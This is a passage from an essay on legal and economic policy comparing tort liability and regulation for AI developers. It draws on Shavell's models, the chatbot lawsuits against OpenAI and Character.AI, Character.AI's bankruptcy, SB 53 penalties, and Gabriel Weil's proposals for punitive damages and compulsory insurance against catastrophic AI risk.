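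A contested award of damages would leave OpenAI freer, since it could pay and change nothing. Its lawyers would still want more say over launches and would worry about what engineers write down. The jury in K.G.M.'s case saw Meta's internal documents, and a company that followed the trial might commission less research into how its own product harms people. The lost research would be hard to measure because there would be no record of it.

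Under a statute such as the AI LEAD Act, every AI developer would need to be able to show which safer designs it had considered and why it had rejected them. Judges would still have to decide what "reasonable" meant, so for the first few years the effect on companies might be much the same as if courts had set the duties.

A catastrophic-risk statute would change the decision to release a model, because an official could find the company's safeguards inadequate. The company would have to leave time for that review before a launch, and might have to hold back a finished model while it improved its safeguards.

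If courts and legislatures both set duties, the effect on AI companies depends on whether meeting the federal standard protects them from liability. The 1966 federal car safety law set only a minimum, while the approved Roundup label shielded Monsanto. A developer with that protection would have little legal reason to do more than the statute required.

### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the standard comparison of the two routes. It considers four factors: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

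He had given much of the argument a mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A company spends x on care. An accident doing harm h happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Society does best if the company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company that has only lawsuits to fear minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

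where q is the chance that victims sue, y is the most the company can pay, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and that amount. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same and lawsuits alone produce the right amount of care. Otherwise the company spends too little.

Companies must meet a regulator's standard whether or not anybody sues. But in Shavell's model the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard that suits the average. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

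Shavell found that using both regulation and lawsuits is usually best. The regulator can set a somewhat lower standard than it would need alone, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier companies to exceed it. But if victims rarely sue, or companies can pay for only a small fraction of the harm, no company does more than the standard requires, so adding lawsuits to regulation achieves nothing.

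| Factor | Chatbot injury | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The company, which has the conversations and test results | Nobody knows it well. Developers know the models, and governments know more about weapons and attackers |
| Whether the company could pay | A large developer could, but a small one might not | No company could |
| Whether victims would sue | Bereaved families with transcripts probably would. Lonely or misinformed users mostly would not | Only if investigators traced the disaster to a model |
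| Administrative cost | Courts examine only the conversations that went wrong | A regulator has only a few developers to watch |

Most of the chatbot column favours liability, with some regulation for companies that couldn't pay and for harms that nobody would sue over. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can afford to examine a company's conduct in much more detail than an inspector who has to check everyone, because courts look into it only when somebody has been hurt.

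Shavell's 1984 article includes significant hazards to health and the environment among the activities that governments should regulate directly. Mass-casualty risks from AI come close to this category, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen fits it. The weakest part of the case for regulation is officials' limited knowledge, because they would depend heavily on developers to explain their models, though government testers could reduce this dependence.

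### What companies have changed so far

OpenAI changed ChatGPT before any judge had ruled on the Raines' suit. The family sued in late August 2025, and OpenAI announced parental controls on September 2 (Yu, 2025, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*). OpenAI released the controls on September 29. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) describes them as one of several changes that followed the suit.

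A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, voice and image generation. Linked accounts also get stricter content filters, which only the parent can remove. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a small team reviews possible signs of self-harm and contacts the parents if it finds acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that users could get around its guardrails.

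The lawsuit was probably not the only reason OpenAI introduced parental controls. OpenAI says it worked with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its restructuring plan, so it had another reason to please them. CHILD USA, a child-protection group, called the controls a meaningful shift but criticised them for being optional and relying on imperfect detection. A teenager whose parents don't know about the account gets none of the protections that require a linked parent account.

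On the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, Character.AI announced changes meant to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it decided to end open-ended chats for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. That affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The company said it was responding to news reports and regulators. Futurism noted that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits, but a defendant would be unlikely to concede that its accusers had a point.

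### What happened when Character.AI ran out of money

Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentions high costs before possible liabilities from litigation. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and also emphasises development costs. Lawsuits were evidently one of several causes.

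Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that a company's voluntary changes may not last. Forty attorneys general told the court that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A buyer would still have to obey SB 243, California's chatbot law, but that law doesn't bar minors from open-ended chat.

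Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to sell or license substantially all its assets, which included users' conversations. Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of that data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). Forty-two attorneys general then opposed the sale outright. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

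On December 2, Character Technologies announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property and certain other assets. Together the bids equal about a fifth of the Miami jury's award against Tesla over a single crash. Anyone who won a large judgment against the company now would probably have to share that money with its other creditors.

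Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, a problem Shavell (1986) analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. One remedy is to let victims also sue a richer party that had some control over the injurer. Garcia used a version of this remedy when she sued Google along with Character Technologies.

### Safety frameworks, insurance and warnings to investors

SB 53 has probably changed the legal status of safety frameworks more than their content. California can now fine a company for breaking its own promises, so the company's lawyers have reason to remove the ambitious ones and to make sure engineers keep the rest.

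Some insurers have reacted to AI by covering less of it. Verisk, a company whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. They mainly affect businesses that use AI. If a shop's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the shop's own policy may not pay, and the shop will then seek the money from the developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower.

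Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if they don't. Anthropic warned in one of these disclosures that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Securities law therefore requires some safety disclosure even without an AI statute, but it serves investors, who mainly want to know what an accident would cost them.

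### A $1 million fine and a damages bill

A company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter earns $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation, in about 13 minutes.

Suppose the same company faces 44 private suits and ten from states, as OpenAI does. The previous estimates gave an 85% chance that judges would leave some injury claims for a jury. If they do, suppose each private suit costs the company $6 million on average, the size of K.G.M.'s verdict. The expected cost of the private suits is then 0.85 × 44 × $6 million, or about $224 million.

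The estimated chance of a settlement with the states was 65%. Assuming a settlement would include all ten states and pay each the $116.2 million that TikTok guaranteed Alabama, this adds 0.65 × 10 × $116.2 million, or $755 million. The total is about $980 million, nearly a thousand times the fine and roughly nine days' revenue.

The assumptions are rough. If the families got $1 million each and the states got nothing, the total would be only $37 million. If the states got what Meta agreed to pay, the total would be billions. Almost any reasonable figure is far above $1 million.

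However, the company's spending on safety should depend on how much of these costs it can avoid. A safeguard that would prevent a fifth of them is worth up to $196 million to the company. Avoiding a single violation of SB 53 is worth at most $1 million, and less if the state might never notice the violation.

Other statutes carry much larger penalties. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would cost this company $1.2 billion, more than the estimated damages. If the company earned all its revenue from one model, a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cost it about $5 billion. A power to stop sales would therefore matter more to a large developer than the fines under any American law now in force.

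### What earlier duties achieved

Breach notification laws are the nearest precedent for disclosure duties. States adopted them in different years, so Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti could compare identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 across states, before and after each law. In their 2011 article, they estimated that the laws had reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. A 6.1% reduction is worth having, but it gives little support to the expectation that SB 53 will make AI much safer through publicity alone.

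The tobacco settlement affected smoking mainly by raising prices. On the day the states signed it in November 1998, the largest manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, roughly a fifth of the retail price at the time. Americans smoked about 465 billion cigarettes in 1998 and 435 billion in 1999, a fall of around 6%, but smoking was already declining, so the settlement did not cause all of the drop. The companies' payments rose and fell with sales, so the settlement worked rather like a tax on each pack, with smokers paying much of it and the cigarettes themselves unchanged.

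AI developers could pass the cost of lawsuits on to subscribers. A user might then pay more for a chatbot with the same faults, unless a settlement also changed the product.

The largest claims concern cars. In 2015 Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He estimated how much each technology reduced the risk of death, mostly by comparing vehicles with and without it, then calculated how many more people would have died in recorded crashes without any of them.

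That total measures the effect of the technology, and only part of it is due to the law, because carmakers had already introduced many of the features voluntarily. Kahane's count also begins eight years before the first standards took effect.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had saved no lives. He used data from before 1966 to predict how many people would have died without the standards, and found that the actual number was about the same. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove more dangerously, and that more pedestrians died as a result. Most later research contradicted him. In 1984, Robert Crandall and John Graham used a longer record and concluded that the standards had saved many lives, even after allowing for riskier driving.

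Peltzman's estimate depends on a trend that might have changed anyway, and Kahane's leaves out changes in how people drive. A statute that copies what AI companies already do would be just as hard to assess, because its supporters could credit it with improvements already under way.

Companies' liability costs can rise without reducing innovation, although companies often warn otherwise. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that at low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more product research and more new products. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. At very high levels the effect reversed, because a company that fears too many lawsuits gives up on a product instead of looking for a safer design.

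Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a case where liability risk was high. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued the much larger companies that had supplied its materials. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, and patenting in implants fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. In 1998, Congress limited the suppliers' liability. Something similar could happen to companies that supply models to chatbot start-ups if courts held them responsible for everything the start-ups did with the models.

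### Weil's case for using tort law against catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, accepts that ordinary lawsuits can't deal with a disaster but thinks a modified tort system could. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the observation that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events too large to compensate for.

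Suppose a model has one chance in 5,000 each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, and count each death as a loss of $10 million. The harm would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $2 billion a year. If the company can pay at most $100 billion, its expected damages are only $20 million a year, 1% of the expected harm. Weil uses the same death toll in a Noema essay and points out that once a company is certain to go bankrupt, a worse disaster costs it nothing more.

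Weil would collect the missing 99% earlier, through punitive damages in suits over smaller accidents caused by the same danger. If such an accident happened about once every ten years, courts would have to award $19.8 billion in punitive damages for each one to make up the difference. A very large company could pay that, and would have a strong reason to reduce the risk beforehand, which is the purpose of the award.

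Weil also wants strict liability for harm from frontier AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the technology to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, for which the law makes people pay for harm even if they were careful. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives a reason for this choice. A company that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much of the activity it carries out. Strict liability makes it pay for those accidents too. The difference matters for an AI developer's decision about whether to release a dangerous model at all, as well as how carefully to release it.

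The third part of the plan is compulsory insurance. At a February talk (Harvard College, 2026), Weil was due to propose insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer that its model was reasonably safe before releasing it.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung expect tort law to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people, and doesn't require a regulator to know in advance which safeguards work. Weil's argument is strongest on the second point, which is Shavell's first factor.

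### Replies on insolvency, causation and delay

Punitive damages solve the insolvency problem only if smaller accidents come first. If a related accident happened only once in a thousand years, the award in the example would have to be nearly $2 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give a warning. He also accepts that courts can't sensibly hold one laboratory liable for the harm done when its rivals speed up to catch it.

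A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In a reply to a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how strongly the small harm and the large risk are correlated. Awards should be high if fixing one would also fix the other. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate a relationship that AI researchers dispute.

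Judges might not allow such awards. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case. TXO v. Alliance (1993) is more helpful to Weil. There the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. But the potential victims there were much easier to identify than a million people who might die in a disaster.

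Shavell explains in a 2005 survey that compulsory insurance improves safety when insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly. If they can't, full cover makes the company less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Few insurers can judge a frontier model today, and some are excluding AI from their policies altogether. If no insurer sold the required policy, the requirement would amount to a ban.

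American nuclear liability law offers a compromise. Reactor owners must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and if an accident's damages exceed that, all of them pay into a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In return, federal law caps their liability. A similar pool would give each AI developer a reason to watch the others, but the cap would bring back the problem Weil set out to solve.

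Shavell's survey also discusses a tax equal to the expected harm. A company that can't pay for a disaster can often afford a smaller, certain charge for the risk. In the example, the developer would pay $2 billion a year, even if no accident had happened. But the government would have to estimate the risk, and estimates for AI differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

Causation is harder to prove in a catastrophe than in a death linked to a chatbot, where the family has a transcript. If a terrorist released a pathogen after consulting several AI models, some textbooks and a friend, the victims would have to show that one company's model made a substantial difference. Punitive damages in smaller cases avoid part of this problem because those victims can usually prove their own injuries, but they would still have to connect the injuries to a larger danger.

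Delay may be the most serious objection. Chatbot suits take years, while developers release new models every few months. An award in 2030 would concern a model that its maker had already retired. Weil can reply that companies respond to expected damages well before a court orders any, as OpenAI did with its parental controls. But those controls were cheap, and the suit concerned a death that had already happened. This doesn't show that a developer would postpone a model worth billions of dollars because of an award that no court has made.

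Weil's proposal fits best alongside a statute. Shavell's model suggests that lawsuits add nothing when companies can pay only a tiny share of the harm, and Weil's punitive awards are meant to raise that share. If the awards worked even moderately well, they would push the riskiest developers to take more care than a regulator required.

### Whether early duties protect large companies

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and reports over billions of dollars in revenue, and a start-up can't. In a 2005 survey, Shavell made the related point that requiring companies to hold a minimum level of assets can exclude small ones whose products would do more good than harm.

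The best evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Most of the effect had gone by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

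The American frontier laws have a revenue threshold that spares start-ups most of the cost, a safeguard the privacy law largely lacked. This considerably weakens the argument against SB 53. The threshold could still discourage a company just below it from growing, and a catastrophic-risk standard might also have to cover small developers, because they too can release dangerous models.

Lawsuits have no such threshold. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013) that courts make mistakes, and the resulting unpredictability discourages companies from entering a market or trying new things. They say safety standards can help newcomers if companies that meet them face lower damages or, in some cases, none. A start-up would then know what it had to do and could tell its investors the risk.

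Their argument works only if officials can tell reasonably well beforehand which companies are dangerous. If the standard is too low, a company that meets it keeps its protection and the victims get nothing, as happened to John Durnell. Large companies also have more influence over the standard. The tobacco and Meta settlements both put pressure on competitors to accept similar costs.

Character.AI's bankruptcy fits the theory that lawsuits hurt small companies most. Google, a defendant in the same suit, settled and carried on. However, Character.AI was expensive to run and had given up its teenage users, so it might have failed without any lawsuits. One bankruptcy isn't enough evidence to separate those causes, and the AI laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition.
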